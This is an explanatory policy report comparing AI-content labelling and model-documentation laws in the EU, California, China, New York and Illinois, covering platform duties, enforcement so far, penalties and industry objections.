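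The Commission's 2024 guidance on elections recommends clear labels that stay on posts when people reshare them. Under a code of conduct on disinformation, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have also promised to keep policies against manipulative uses of AI. Neither the guidance nor the code specifies what a label should look like, how a platform should find AI content or how many mistakes are acceptable. A platform that labels a third of its deepfakes can therefore argue that it has taken reasonable steps, particularly if it also removes some of the worst.

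The Digital Services Act covers posts that Article 50 misses, including those by hobbyists and fakes made with ordinary editing software. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the limit under Article 50. Very large platforms must also pay for an annual independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

The Commission has already used some of these powers. In December 2025, in a case that did not involve AI labels, it fined X €120 million, partly because X misled users by selling the blue tick that had once meant a verified account, and partly because X obstructed researchers' access to public data.

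A direct duty on platforms could put labels on more deepfakes than full compliance with Article 50 by professionals. Suppose hobbyists post 60 of every 100 deepfakes on a platform and professionals post the other 40. If 80% of the professionals obey Article 50, viewers see 32 labels, and raising compliance to 100% would increase that only to 40. If the platform must label every file that arrives with a readable mark, and 75 of the 100 do, viewers see 75 labels.

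### California and China put duties on platforms

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to companies whose AI tools for images, video or audio have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed a hidden disclosure in the output, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a violation that lasts a year could cost about $1.8 million. The law does not cover text, and users decide whether a picture carries the visible disclosure.

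An amendment passed in 2025 adds duties for platforms with more than two million monthly users. From 1 January 2027, they must check content for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and tell users when the data shows that AI made or substantially altered the content. They may not knowingly strip the data. From the same date, websites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that leaves no disclosure in its output. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let people embed in a picture proof that the device captured it.

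These rules address several of the gaps auditors found in Europe. Platforms can no longer ignore a standard mark or knowingly delete it, and developers find it harder to distribute a generator that doesn't mark its output. The amendment also gives photographers a way to prove that a picture is real, which the implied truth experiments suggest is the best remedy for misplaced trust in unlabelled posts. But if the maker of a fake removes the mark before uploading it, the platform still has no mark to detect.

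China goes further. Under its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, AI services must add both visible labels and metadata to their output, and people who post AI content must declare it. A platform has to check the metadata and then choose among three notices:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
- If the metadata is missing but the user declares the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
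- If both are missing but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI.

A national standard sets the wording of visible labels. On an image, the characters' height must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shorter side. On a video, the label must appear at the start for at least two seconds. Platforms also write their own metadata into the files, which helps the next platform recognise those files.

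The "suspected" notice is the only requirement in the three regimes that informs viewers when nobody has disclosed the use of AI before a post reaches the platform. It also carries the greatest risk of error. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unmarked posts are AI-generated, and that the platform's detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the 900 genuine ones. Then 45 of its 125 "suspected" labels, or 36%, are wrong. A platform that faces punishment for missing AI content, but not for wrongly flagging genuine content, has a reason to flag even more.

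Outsiders cannot measure that error rate in China because the rules give researchers no right to platform data. The internet regulator that polices the labels also censors political speech, and a "suspected" label would help discredit genuine footage that embarrasses an official. Other countries could copy the graded notices but publish error rates and let people contest labels.

The Chinese measures also leave one opening for deception. An AI service can give a user a file without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record for at least six months, which may help the authorities trace a fake, but viewers get no warning.

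### Enforcement so far

China has the longest record of enforcement. Its internet regulator listed missing labels among the targets of a campaign against AI misuse in April 2025, before the labeling measures took effect.

There are no publicly known fines under Article 50 from its first four months of application in the EU. That is a short time, since more than a year passed between France's cookie guidelines and the fines that led websites to change. The first cases will probably involve companies that regulators can easily find, such as AI suppliers and advertisers.

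National authorities enforce most of Article 50, while the EU's AI Office handles AI systems whose supplier also built the underlying model. Both can open a case on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. Relying on complaints would repeat the weakness of New York City's hiring law. Authorities could instead run the kind of upload tests researchers already use, and the code's free detectors would help.

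Customers sometimes punish companies for not disclosing their use of AI, even when the law does not. Lewis Silkin describes a backlash against the American clothing retailer J.Crew after shoppers noticed that it had used AI-generated product photographs without saying so. Economists' unravelling argument relies on this sort of reaction. But the backlash happened because shoppers could tell that the photographs were AI-generated, and such reactions will become rarer as AI images improve.

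### New rules for model documentation

The first laws on model documentation were written mainly for regulators and businesses. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. A voluntary code published in July 2025 supplies a standard form, which should make documents easier to compare than model cards are now. But developers give the form to the AI Office when it asks, and parts of it to companies that build on the model. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training data, so journalists and researchers can't use the form to check a developer's claims.

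Developers of the most capable models must also assess severe risks. Under the code, they send the AI Office a report on each model and normally let independent evaluators test it. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. Meta refused to sign this code but later signed the one on marking AI content.

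California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes more of the documentation public. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

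A large developer that released a new frontier model and published its report weeks later, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now break the law. The law still leaves room for argument over whether an updated model is different enough to need a report.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as confidentiality allows. A vague statement, such as Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI had sped up its research, is harder to punish.

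A larger limitation is that the law focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer can comply without publishing how often its model gives wrong medical advice or how its performance differs between groups of people, although researchers invented model cards to report such information.

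New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers similar ground but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028.

The value of the Illinois audits will depend on what the auditors can see and who chooses them. An auditor who reads only published documents would miss the kind of internal evidence that troubled METR, and one who depends on developers' fees could become as lenient as TRUSTe.

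The state fines are also small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. Under the EU's limit of 3%, the larger developer could pay up to $300 million. A published violation might still hurt a developer's reputation with customers and legislators.

### The industry's objections

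Companies warn that people will stop noticing labels if every picture carries one. The EU's drafters partly addressed this concern. The labeling duty covers deepfakes and some text, minor edits need no label, and, according to a European Commission summary of the second draft, the drafters dropped a proposed distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted content. Label fatigue is a good reason to limit visible labels, but it doesn't justify leaving out hidden marks, which viewers don't see.

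A narrow labelling duty leaves more AI pictures unlabelled, and people may wrongly trust them. The experiments so far were too short to show whether this misplaced trust does more harm than label fatigue.

A related objection is that detailed labels put readers off. PPC Land cites research in which long disclosures that named the tools and described human oversight reduced readers' trust more than short ones did. This finding helps publishers choose a label, but it doesn't show which label informs readers best, because a label should lower trust in an article that deserves less of it.

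Smaller companies also worry about the cost of two marks, a detector, regular tests and documentation. The code lets them use marks and detectors supplied by others, and providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of detection requests. About half of the first 190 or so signatories were small, recently founded companies. The cost did not deter them, but companies that found it too high would not be on the list. Labelled posts can also lose attention. A labelling duty for every competitor would spread this loss evenly, but only if regulators caught those who ignored it.

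The objection that the technology is unsettled is stronger. According to the code, no single marking technique can yet meet all four of the law's requirements, watermarks have no common standards, and software for spotting unmarked AI content is too immature to rely on. Lawmakers responded by requiring only what is technically feasible, and the AI Office will review the code at least every two years.

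This flexibility protects companies from impossible demands, but it also lets them argue about what is feasible in each case. The flexibility matters less for marks that already work. Unsettled technology cannot explain why platforms missed many intact marks in the September upload test.
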